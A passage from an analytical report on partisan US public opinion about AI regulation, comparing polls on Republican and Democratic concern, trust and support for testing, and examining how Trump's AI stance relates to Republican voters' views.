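where *P* and *L* are the average scores for populism and loyalty, *M* stands for MAGA Republicans and *O* for the others. Imagine that both scores run from 0 to 10, that each point of populism raises support for strict rules by three percentage points, and that each point of loyalty lowers it by two, because Trump prefers light regulation. If MAGA Republicans score two points higher on populism and three points higher on loyalty, the gap is (3 × 2) − (2 × 3), which is zero. A pollster who looked only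 at the MAGA label would conclude that populism had nothing to do with views on AI, even though in this example it has a large effect. To separate the two, a survey has to measure both in the same people.

The UMass result fits this account. The strongest MAGA supporters were the most willing to live near a technology company's data center, when they would be expected to be the least willing if the MAGA label mainly measured suspicion of powerful corporations. Loyalty to a president who champions AI could explain their willingness, but so could a general liking for construction and industry.

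Several polls have measured distrust of the people who build AI, which is one part of populism. Quinnipiac University (2025) asked Americans whether the people and organizations leading AI development represented their interests. Only 5% said yes and 37% said no. The question is useful here because it doesn't mention Trump or either party. But 54% said they didn't know enough to answer, so most people did not yet have a settled belief that an AI elite was working against them, though a politician might be able to persuade them of it.

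A question that mentions the president is harder to interpret. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) asked who benefits most when the president makes AI policies. Among respondents, 49% chose Big Tech, 7% chose ordinary consumers and families, and 6% chose workers. Tech Oversight campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and the survey had just asked whether the Trump administration was too close to them. More importantly, a Democrat who dislikes Trump has a reason to answer "Big Tech" whatever they think of corporations, and a loyal MAGA Republican has a reason to avoid that answer. As a measure of anti-corporate feeling, the question would overstate populism among Democrats and understate it among MAGA Republicans.

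Distrust of the industry also has limits. In its December 2025 poll, Fox asked voters whom they trusted most to regulate AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). The differences among the top three are within the margin of error, but a strongly anti-corporate, populist public would be unlikely to choose the companies about as often as its elected representatives. Some respondents may have picked the industry because they distrust politicians more, which would itself be a populist reason for leaving the companies alone.

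Populists might also doubt the warnings about AI, because many of the best-known ones come from the people building it. In Politico's September poll, around half of adults thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone sincerely believe it, but 26% thought these leaders were trying to make their products look more powerful or important. A voter who assumes that corporations always lie could easily be in the second group. That voter might want strict rules for AI companies and enjoy seeing Senator Hawley attack them, but still dismiss warnings of human extinction as marketing.

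## Whether Republican opinion has held over time

Republicans have become less worried about AI since 2023, but their support for regulating it has held steady or grown slightly. Democrats have become more worried and now trust the government and the AI companies less. The best evidence comes from pollsters who asked the same question more than once, because differently worded polls can give different results even when nobody has changed their mind.

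Pew Research Center has the longest record. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) breaks down Pew's figures on general concern about AI by party, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) does the same for confidence in the government and in AI companies. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a university project that has tracked opinion since late 2024.

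Three other organizations have repeated questions about regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did so twice in 2026. Navigator Research, a polling project with an advisory committee of progressive strategists, asked in December 2025 (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*) and again for *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Maryland ran surveys on AI policy in 2024 and 2025. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports the second.

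| Response | Source | Period | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Anderson and Bishop | 2023 to 2025 | 59% to 50% | 46% to 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Gottfried and colleagues | 2024 to 2026 | 70% to 61% | 54% to 74% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | Gottfried and colleagues | 2024 to 2026 | 60% to 53% | 59% to 65% |
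| Confident that AI will act in the public interest | Rutgers | Late 2024 to summer 2026 | 45% to 56% | 56% to 44% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | Early to mid-2026 | 53% to 58% | 77% to 80% |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | December 2025 to October 2026 | 59% to 61% | 63% to 74% |
| Favor required testing of AI before use | Program for Public Consultation | 2024 to 2025 | 76% to 84% | 88% to 81% |

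### Less worry and more trust

Pew's question on concern is good for measuring change. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The wording in Pew Research Center (2026) includes an instruction to switch the order of the first two answers, so neither gains from always coming first.

Pew interviewed about 5,000 people in June 2025, so the nine-point fall in concern among Republicans is very unlikely to be due to chance. Republicans were probably still more concerned than in 2021. That year, 37% of all adults and 31% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited, which implies that about 43% of Republicans did, if the parties were similar in size.

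The national figure for concern barely changed between 2023 (52%) and 2025 (50%) because falling concern among Republicans nearly canceled out rising concern among Democrats. It returned to 52% in June 2026, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks that result down only by age, so Republican concern could have kept falling since 2025 or started to rise again.

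Some of the fall could come from people joining or leaving the party, but many longtime Republicans have probably become less worried too. If newcomers had replaced 15% of Republicans and nobody else had changed their mind, the newcomers would need to be 60 points less concerned than the people they replaced to lower the party's figure by nine points.

The two parties also switched positions on whether they trust the government to regulate AI, most likely because Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between Pew's two surveys. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats told Pew that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union (54%), so their distrust seems to be more about who regulates AI than about regulation itself.

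Republicans have also become friendlier to the industry. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The Rutgers figures show a larger swing in confidence in AI, though they come from an online sample of volunteers that the researchers didn't weight by party.

This trend may already have peaked. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Gallup and Bentley University report that the share of Republicans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. Republicans remained the most trusting political group, but their trust fell more than that of Democrats or independents. Pew compared 2024 with 2026, so it could have missed a rise in trust followed by a partial fall. Gallup also found that the share of all Americans who think AI does more harm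 than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. It didn't publish that result by party.

### Support for regulation

Annenberg's five-point rise among Republicans is too small to be sure of. Annenberg interviewed about 510 Republicans in each wave. If the two waves were separate samples, the change would have a margin of error of about ±8 points after weighting. The real margin is smaller, probably about ±6, because Annenberg reinterviewed 93% of the original respondents, which reduces sampling noise. Even the change among all adults, from 65% to 68%, was within its margin of error.

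Most of the Republicans who changed their answer seem to have come from the group that thought the government had done "about the right amount", which shrank from 38% to 31%. Republicans hadn't become more pessimistic about AI, as the share who expected it to harm the country went from 38% to 36%. People can also start to answer "too little" without wanting stricter rules than before, if they think AI has advanced while the government has done nothing new.

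Many people who like AI also want more regulation. In Annenberg's first wave, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it, though this group had only 84 people. This helps explain how Republicans could grow less worried without turning against regulation.

Republican opinion in Annenberg's survey shifted far more on data centers. The share who opposed building new ones nearby rose from 39% to 54% in four months, well beyond the margin of error.

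Only Annenberg's August report, which gives both waves, allows a reliable comparison between them, because Annenberg changed how it sorted people by party after publishing the first wave. In the May report, 72% of independents said "too little", but the August report gives 61% for the same survey. Comparing the May report with the summer results would suggest that independents' support for regulation had dropped by 11 points, when it hadn't moved.

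Navigator's headline figure rose from 60% to 66%, but Republicans contributed little to this. Their support rose two points while Democrats' rose 11, widening the gap between the parties from 4 points to 13. If Navigator interviewed about 400 people from each party each time, the Republican rise is well within the margin of error, while the Democratic rise probably isn't. Support for regulation still crosses party lines, as Navigator says, since 61% of Republicans want more of it. However, the December question encouraged that answer by describing regulation as a way to limit AI's "potential negative impact on society".

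In the Maryland surveys, by contrast, Republican support for testing rose and Democratic support fell. In February 2024, Republicans were 12 points less likely than Democrats to favor tests by the government or an independent body (Program for Public Consultation, 2024). By August 2025, they were three points more likely. Republicans may be more willing to accept government testing when a Republican is president. But the samples differed. The 2024 survey questioned 3,610 registered voters from one company's panel, and the 2025 survey questioned 1,202 adults from several panels.

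Two Fox News polls with identical results don't show that opinion held steady, because they asked different questions. In December 2025, voters preferred careful AI development to rapid development by 80% to 19%. In May 2026, they preferred protecting the public interest to promoting innovation, also by 80% to 19% (Fox News, 2026). The parties differed little on the May question, with 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats putting the public interest first. The phrase "protecting public interests" probably raised support in both parties, since few people would want to choose against it.

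### Agreeing on risk, disagreeing on pace

In October 2025, University of Wisconsin researchers asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought it at least "somewhat risky". "Somewhat risky" was the middle of five answers, so those totals include many people with only mild concerns. But the parties were also nearly equal in the top two answers, which 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose.

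They agreed about benefits as well. According to the detailed table, about 76% of each party thought AI would be at least somewhat beneficial for society. (The report's summary gives 84% for Republicans, which appears to be a mistake, since it repeats their figure for risk.)

A year later, between September 24 and 28, 2026, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly. But similar shares of both parties, and about eight in ten adults overall, said the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control.

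These answers are compatible because the questions involve different judgments. Someone can call AI risky without weighing the risk against anything else, but calling its development too fast means deciding that the benefits of speed aren't worth the risk. A Republican might also insist that people always be able to shut an AI system down and still think companies are developing AI at about the right pace.

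The parties also worry about different harms. In its summer survey, Annenberg asked what effect AI would have in several areas over the next ten years.

| Area where AI will have a negative effect | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 37% | 58% | 21 points |
| Jobs | 50% | 66% | 16 points |
| Children's safety online | 57% | 66% | 9 points |
| Privacy and data security | 65% | 74% | 9 points |

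When people are asked about the overall pace of AI, they can count all of these harms, so Democrats have more reasons to say "too fast". A question about one danger that both parties take seriously will produce a smaller gap. AP-NORC found the same pattern in people's priorities. The parties agreed on human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but differed more on limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries.

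Republicans and Democrats also differ about what the government should do. In the Wisconsin survey, 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research. The gap was smaller for industry funding, which 57% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans supported. Republicans saw about as much risk and benefit in AI as Democrats did, but were less supportive of public spending on it. The same preference could lead them to oppose federal action on AI risks they acknowledge.

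The partisan gap on AI's pace may be smaller than AP-NORC's poll suggests. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. The gap could have widened from 5 points to 22 over the summer, perhaps under the influence of party leaders, but the questions' wording may also explain some of the difference. AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S.", which could make people think of foreign competitors. In its poll, 8% said AI was developing too slowly, compared with 1% in YouGov's. The two polls also used different kinds of panel, so they can't show how much opinion in either party changed.

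### Has the order of 2023 reversed?

In the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters agreed that AI may risk humanity's future. In Politico's poll of September 2026, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The two polls asked different questions, so the reversal may not reflect a change in opinion.

The questions differ too much to support that conclusion. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible but very unlikely could agree with the Ipsos statement and still choose a low rating on Politico's scale. The groups also differ, because "Trump voters" were his 2020 voters in one poll and his 2024 voters in the other.

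Polls taken in the same month can rank the parties in opposite order on AI regulation if they ask different questions. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead. More Republicans (48%) than Democrats (42%) chose limited regulation. In Annenberg's survey that same month, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to want more regulation.

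A newer Reuters/Ipsos poll doesn't settle the question either. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking jobs in their household. Democrats may have been more worried about jobs all along, since in 2023 they were already 13 points more likely than Republicans to want companies to pay a penalty for replacing workers with AI.

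The firmest evidence comes from a question Pew has repeated. Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2023, but that lead had disappeared by June 2025. The parties have switched places on trust in the government and confidence in AI. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 question about the danger to humanity, so a reversal there is plausible but unproven. Either way, 60% of Trump voters still see at least a moderate risk.

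None of these series tracks a religious group. Pew, Annenberg, Navigator, Gallup and the two university projects publish their trends by characteristics such as party or age. The American Bible Society surveyed devout Americans in 2024 and 2026, but the published comparisons with other people come from different questions. Fox News (2026) found in April that 52% of Catholic voters had a favorable view of AI, close to the 53% of Republicans, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with.

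Party trends are a poor substitute for trends among evangelicals. If evangelicals are about 36% of Republicans, the nine-point fall in Republican concern could reflect a 14-point fall among other Republicans and no change among evangelicals, or a 25-point fall among evangelicals and no change among other Republicans. Pew records its panelists' religion, so it could measure the change among evangelicals from interviews it has already done.

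### Opinion after hearing both sides

Stable support can still be shallow if people have rarely heard the case against it. It can also hide people changing their minds in opposite directions. Annenberg's reinterviews give some idea of how often people change their minds. On a scale where 1 means that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 means that the first answer doesn't help predict the second, people's expectations of AI's effect on the country scored 0.64 over four months. Views on local data centers scored 0.55. So people's first answers partly predict their later ones, but many answers shift. Annenberg didn't publish a score for regulation or for Republicans alone.

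The Maryland researchers tested more directly how firmly people held their views, by showing them arguments before asking for their decision. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full questionnaire. Respondents first read a briefing on AI's benefits and dangers, which mentioned that some experts fear AI could become uncontrollable and others think this fear is exaggerated. They then read a proposal to require tests of any AI used for important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. The government or an independent body would run the tests, and a program that failed couldn't go into general use.

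Respondents then read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order, and rated how convincing each was. Experts from each side had reviewed the material. Republicans found the opposing arguments more convincing than Democrats did.

| Argument against required testing | Republicans convinced | Democrats convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bureaucrats would gain too much power and could insert their own bias | 73% | 69% |
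| Industry can test its products faster than the government can | 69% | 60% |
| Existing laws already make companies liable for harm | 66% | 60% |
| Companies that harm customers will lose them, so the market will solve the problem | 66% | 54% |
| So much caution would raise costs and hurt innovation | 65% | 57% |

Republicans favored the proposal anyway, by 84% to 16%. At least 57% of them must have found the argument about bureaucrats convincing and still supported the tests. They found the arguments in favor more convincing, with 77% to 86% persuaded by each. Hearing the conservative case against regulation therefore didn't stop most Republicans from supporting the tests. Most also supported safety tests when the AI Policy Institute mentioned opponents' objections.

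The 84% probably overstates how strongly Republicans felt. Respondents also rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and 76% of Republicans gave it more than 5. At least 8% of Republicans therefore favored a proposal they considered no better than tolerable. The lack of a "not sure" option in the final question would have pushed such people to pick a side. The researchers didn't ask for people's opinions before showing them the arguments, so nobody knows how many changed their minds or in which direction.

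In the reddest quarter of the country, 74% of all adults favored the tests, compared with 85% in the bluest quarter. Republicans in red states might be less supportive than Republicans elsewhere, but much of the difference could come from independents, only 63% of whom favored the tests nationally.

The proposal covered AI that makes decisions about loans and jobs, so the results are weak evidence of whether Republicans would keep supporting limits on superintelligence. The survey's five arguments against testing also did not include competition with China, the argument Republican leaders use most. Republicans who worry about losing the AI race were therefore not asked to weigh that worry against testing.

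The researchers did present a similar argument when they asked about an international treaty to ban weapons that use AI to choose and fire on targets without a human decision. Respondents read that countries or terrorist groups that refused to sign, or signed and cheated, would gain an advantage over those that obeyed. Among Republicans, 65% found the argument that included this claim convincing, yet 75% supported the treaty, compared with 77% of Democrats. Support among all respondents had fallen from 81% to 74% since 2024, a larger drop than for any of the domestic rules in the survey.

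## Where Republican leaders and Republican voters part

Most Republican voters want stricter rules for AI, but President Trump has resisted binding ones. These voters may know his position and disagree with it, or they may not yet connect the issue with him. Republicans in Congress have more to fear from voters who knowingly disagree with Trump, because the others might adopt his view once they learn what it is.

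### Trump's position

Trump's main objection to slowing AI down is that China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). He also presents AI as a source of wealth. In August 2026 he wrote that communities would refuse data centers only if they wanted "to end up being backwards and poor" (Zapler, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*, 2026). When the heads of several AI companies asked for regulation in mid-September, he called their warnings a "HOAX" and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

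That month Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was asking people to rely on him instead of on a law. This argument probably appeals most to his firmest supporters, who are unusually confident that the present government can regulate AI properly.

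His administration has worked hardest to limit what states can do. Its AI Action Plan, released in the summer of 2025, opposed regulating AI programs, arguing that this would keep the United States from dominating the field, according to the Program for Public Consultation. The executive order of December 2025 called for a light national framework and told the administration to sue states that try to regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them, according to Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. They overstate the order's effect when they write that it "neutered" the states' ability to regulate, since a president can't repeal a state law by order. But the threat of a lawsuit or a loss of funds could well discourage a legislature from passing an AI law.

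The administration has applied this policy to Republican states too. It told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed HB 286, the state bill on child safety and catastrophic harm, according to Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026).

Trump has been more flexible on testing. The White House considered federal tests in May 2026, but the order he signed on June 2 asked developers to volunteer, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* At the end of September he announced that several leading developers had agreed to follow safety principles. These include independent audits but set no consequences for companies that ignore them, according to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Trump has therefore accepted some voluntary testing while rejecting a slowdown and most binding rules. Voters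 who follow the news only casually could have heard him both endorse safeguards and call the danger a hoax.

### Republicans who disagree with him

Other Republican leaders have openly opposed parts of this program, for different reasons. Senator Josh Hawley objects that AI enriches an elite at working people's expense. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis opposes preemption and tried unsuccessfully to pass an AI "bill of rights" in his state. Steve Bannon, who signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, wants the federal government to act.

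Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has tried to combine regulation with loyalty to the president. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) describes her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as a large proposal that draws on earlier bills in Congress. Part of the acronym stands for "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", which is Trump's complaint about state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, who the institute says works closely with the industry, has reportedly discussed a different federal framework with the White House. Hawley, DeSantis and Blackburn therefore don't form a single faction that a worried Republican could join.

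Trump's own officials also disagree. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said that "we've got to let the private sector cook", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to "make sure that things stay safe". Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the AI Action Plan and has since left the White House, told Politico that Republican voters are mostly "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

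The most striking sign of division is the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to drop the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues note in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed it, along with many state legislators and attorneys general. However, governors had reasons to object that were unrelated to AI's dangers. The moratorium would have taken away some of their states' powers and denied any state that regulated AI access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure.

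The vote also makes Republican senators look more united than they were. Some probably voted with the majority because the moratorium was going to lose anyway. Party leaders tried to pass preemption again within months, which they would hardly have done if nearly every Republican senator firmly opposed it. By October 2026, Congress still hadn't passed a law regulating AI.

### Officeholders before the party had a position

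Republican politicians were less divided a few years ago, mainly because few of them had taken a position. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022 with case studies of AI laws that passed in three states. It found broad support for AI policy in both parties, including for some fairly controversial rules. Legislators had no established party line to follow, and they often deferred to academics whom both sides trusted. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, so the survey is weak evidence by itself, but the case studies support the same findings.

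*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that support for government regulation of AI among local Republican officials rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, in surveys taken before and after ChatGPT first became popular. No party leaders were pressing them to support regulation, so they were probably reacting to the technology and the news about it. Some of the rise could also come from a change in who took part, if different officials answered each year.

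Even so, the Republican officials surveyed in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* were less supportive than Democrats across the two surveys. The party gap was somewhat larger for rules on AI in parole decisions and for bias audits of hiring software than for a general requirement that AI be safe, robust and fair. The parties were divided over criminal justice and discrimination before AI, so this pattern fits the argument of Jacobson and colleagues that AI becomes partisan when politicians attach it to issues one party already regards as its own.

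These surveys show that many Republican officeholders were open to regulation before national leaders began pushing for preemption. They are too old to show what officeholders think now, but the governors' opposition to preemption in 2025 suggests that a good number were still open to regulation.

### What rank-and-file Republicans want

In a May 2026 poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 71% of Republicans wanted the law to require testing, while 17% preferred to leave it to the companies. About three weeks later, Trump issued an order that was much closer to what the 17% wanted.

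The pollster also quoted Sacks and Bessent and asked whose view was closer to the respondent's own. Respondents chose Bessent by 71% to 12%. The question favored Bessent. His quote includes the word "safe", while Sacks's is slang that doesn't mention safety, and the question called the companies "Big Tech". It also identified Sacks as a former official and Bessent as the current Treasury secretary. But both men worked for Trump, so the result does show that Republicans can support oversight without feeling that they are opposing the president.

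Voters gave similar answers after the order. In June, the AI Policy Institute found that 64% of Republicans supported a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release, according to the Star-Telegram.

Ipsos polled registered voters for Reuters in the six days ending October 5, just after Trump announced the companies' voluntary agreement. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats supported stricter government regulation of AI. Among all voters, 57% thought the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. According to 蕃新聞, a third of Republicans held this view of the administration, and 43% of Republicans supported limits on building data centers, compared with 69% of Democrats.

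Republicans can support stricter regulation without faulting the Trump administration. If 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation and 33% faulted the administration, at least 28% wanted stricter regulation and did not fault the administration. That is nearly half of the Republicans who wanted stricter regulation.

An earlier poll by Eichen and colleagues found a smaller majority. In April 2025, three months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. Eichen and colleagues describe the parties as "of one mind" because party made no significant difference after they controlled for ideology and several other characteristics. But ideology and party overlap so heavily that controlling for one removes much of the other's effect. A politician counting votes would still face the 12-point gap, even if conservatism explains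 it better than party loyalty does.

### How people take cues from leaders

The two explanations of the Republican gap depend on how elite cues work. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* gives the standard account. People have little time to study a complicated policy, so they gather only as much information as they need to decide. A slogan or label that shows where their party stands is often enough. People with more education tend to be better at recognizing these cues and defending the positions that go with them. As a result, when party leaders openly disagree, opinion usually divides more sharply among college-educated partisans than among others.

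Trump's position on AI can change a Republican voter's mind only if the voter hears it and gives it more weight than their own worries and anything they have heard from Hawley or DeSantis. If 42% of Republicans knew that Trump favors speed, and a quarter of them stopped putting safety first as a result, Republican support for safety would fall by only about ten points. His position could therefore strongly influence the voters who hear it and still barely change poll results. Evangelicals have less education on average than other Americans, so if the standard account applies to AI, Trump's position may reach them later than it reaches other Republicans.

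Cues can also change which party people support without changing their opinions. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, recounts how party leaders grew more distinct from the 1970s to the 1990s, and liberals and conservatives then moved to the party that matched the views they already held. Republicans who want strict AI rules could likewise switch parties if the parties ever took clearly opposed positions on AI. For now, the parties don't differ much. In an NBC News poll from early March 2026, 33% of registered voters said both parties were inadequate on AI policy and 24% saw little difference between them, according to The Washington Times (2026).

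### Disagreement, or no connection yet?

The AI Policy Institute's poll of September 15 and 16, 2026 is the best evidence on how Republican leaders and voters differ, because the institute asked people what they wanted, what they thought Trump wanted and how they rated him. The figures come from *Trump and AI*.

| Response | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritize safety over innovation | 73% | 80% |
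| Think Trump prioritizes innovation | 42% | 63% |
| Think Trump prioritizes safety | 28% | 3% |
| Not sure what Trump prioritizes | 30% | 34% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 40% | 4% |
| Disapprove of it | 18% | 86% |
| Not sure about it | 42% | 10% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of his job | 77% | 4% |

Only 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation first, and only 18% disapproved of his AI policy, fewer than the 23% who disapproved of his performance as president. If most Republicans knew his position on AI and disagreed with it, the first two figures should be higher. Yet he had spoken publicly about AI just before the interviews, calling the warnings a hoax.

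Some Republicans do seem to disagree with Trump knowingly. At least 15% and at most 42% put safety first while thinking that Trump puts innovation first (the minimum is 73% plus 42%, minus 100%). Together with the 18% who disapproved and the third who told Ipsos that the administration wasn't serious enough, this suggests that between a sixth and a third of Republicans knowingly disagree with him on AI. These limits are rough, because the margin of error for Republicans is about ±7 points, as in the institute's June poll.

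A larger group doesn't see a conflict. Of the 73% who put safety first, at least 31 percentage points were people who thought Trump did too or weren't sure. Those who thought he did may have assumed that a president they like shares their view. They also had some grounds for thinking so, since the White House had discussed federal testing and Trump had told Fox News that AI needed some safeguards.

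The 42% who weren't sure how Trump was handling AI policy are harder to interpret. Some presumably haven't followed the issue. But every self-identified Republican had an opinion on his overall performance, so some of the "not sure" answers could also come from loyal supporters who dislike his AI policy and would rather not criticize him. The pollsters didn't ask a follow-up question about what he had done on AI, which could have separated the two groups.

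Democrats' answers show that ratings of Trump's AI policy don't depend much on knowing what it is. Democrats were about as unsure of his priorities as Republicans were, yet 86% disapproved of his AI policy. At least 23% of Democrats therefore disapproved without saying that he put innovation first. They probably answered according to what they thought of Trump. Republicans did this much less, since only 40% extended their general approval of him to AI.

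Despite their doubts, most Republicans still prefer their own party on AI. In April 2026, a Fox News poll required voters to choose which party would handle AI better, and 84% of Republicans chose their own. This is consistent with many Republicans wanting stricter rules and expecting their own party to write them.

Surveys since Trump took office give some support to both explanations. Republicans grew less worried about AI and more trusting of AI companies and the government, as one would expect if they were adopting their leaders' enthusiasm. In the April 2025 survey by Eichen and colleagues, 53% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats believed that AI would threaten the future of humanity, whereas Republicans had been the more worried party in the differently worded Ipsos poll of 2023. But Republicans' support for regulation didn't fall along with their worry. Either most of Trump's voters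 haven't heard his position on regulation, or they have heard it and weren't persuaded.

Trump's June order, in which he chose voluntary review, provides a rough test of whether Republican voters follow him. A week later, Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's June poll preferred required review to voluntary review by 62% to 24%. The margin was smaller than in May, which could mean that a few had followed him, but differences between the two polls' questions and samples could explain the change on their own. Either way, no large number had followed him within a week.

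Most Republicans probably haven't connected their wish for AI safety to what Trump is doing, but a sizable minority have made the connection and disagree with him. The threat to Republican leaders is therefore smaller than the headline majorities suggest, but it could grow, because voters who learn Trump's position may not adopt it.

### What Trump's name adds

Several polls that found high Republican support for AI safeguards linked the safeguards to Trump or his White House. That cue could have raised the figures. The survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation gives some idea of how much, because it also asked the same Republicans about safeguards without mentioning Trump.

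| Proposal | Trump mentioned? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing of advanced AI before release | Yes | 77% | 12% |
| An agreement with China on AI, on American terms | Yes | 77% | 9% |
| Independent audits of advanced AI companies | No | 85% | 7% |
| Government power to delay a dangerous system | No | 81% | 8% |

The proposals without Trump's name got slightly more support, so Republicans evidently don't need his endorsement to support a safeguard. But they read about his testing plan and his call for safeguards before they reached the questions on audits and delays. Those earlier questions could have made every later safeguard seem like something he would approve of.

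Trump's name may matter more for international agreements, which Republicans usually like less. The May question described Trump negotiating with China and forcing it to accept American rules on AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, the question didn't mention Trump, and only 49% supported shared international safety standards, 28 points fewer than supported the May proposal. His name could explain part of the difference, but the rest of the wording must also explain part of it, since the May question specified that America would set the global standard and, unlike the June question, included no opposing argument.

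Isolating the effect of Trump's name would take an experiment like the one suggested for Pope Leo, and no such experiment on Trump and AI appears to have been published. The closest study is *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and the economy, or to read nothing.

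Without any statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered this by 2.6 points, while the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 and the balanced one by 4.0. So a politician's case for welcoming AI, similar to the economic half of Trump's, hardly reduced the demand for intervention when respondents didn't know who had made it. The statements were about jobs and productivity, so a speech about catastrophe or China might have different effects.

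Battiston and colleagues also found that the statements didn't push people further apart. People responded more to the statement, optimistic or pessimistic, that went against their initial view of AI. Attaching leaders' names to the statements could easily change that pattern, because people would then have a reason to reject a statement from the other side before considering it.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that the source of a message often matters, though not always. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* varied both the party of the person giving information about solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and the way the message presented the idea. Party mattered more. This is a useful comparison with AI because solar geoengineering is another unfamiliar technology on which few people have firm views. In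 *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, correcting false information made people less afraid of vaccines only when the correction came from someone in their own party. This was equally true of Republicans and Democrats.

*How interest groups influence public opinion* found the opposite in a study of a proposed trade agreement between Europe and the United States. The arguments changed readers' opinions, but it made no significant difference which well-known business association or citizens' group the arguments came from. Voters have much stronger feelings about a president than about a business association, so Trump's name probably works more like the party labels in the other two experiments. A campaign group such as Americans for Responsible Innovation may need to rely on its arguments.

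Polls on AI have also tested how Republicans respond when told that Trump supports a safeguard, but none appears to have tested how they respond when told that he opposes one, which is the cue that would matter if Congress took up a strict bill. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, came close when it told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind a bill to block state AI laws, and 71% wanted their own leaders to oppose it. It did not put that question to Republicans. Asking them about their own leaders would have shown whether Republicans who object to such a bill still object when they know that it is Trump's.

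## How many voters this involves, and how much AI matters to them

If the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is right, about 19 million Republicans and Republican leaners would choose a ban on more powerful AI over mandatory safety standards. Roughly three and a half times as many want the government to review advanced AI before release. But only about one voter in fifty calls AI the country's biggest issue. In the November 2026 midterms, most Republicans voted for their party even though most of them opposed an AI data center nearby.

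### The size of each group

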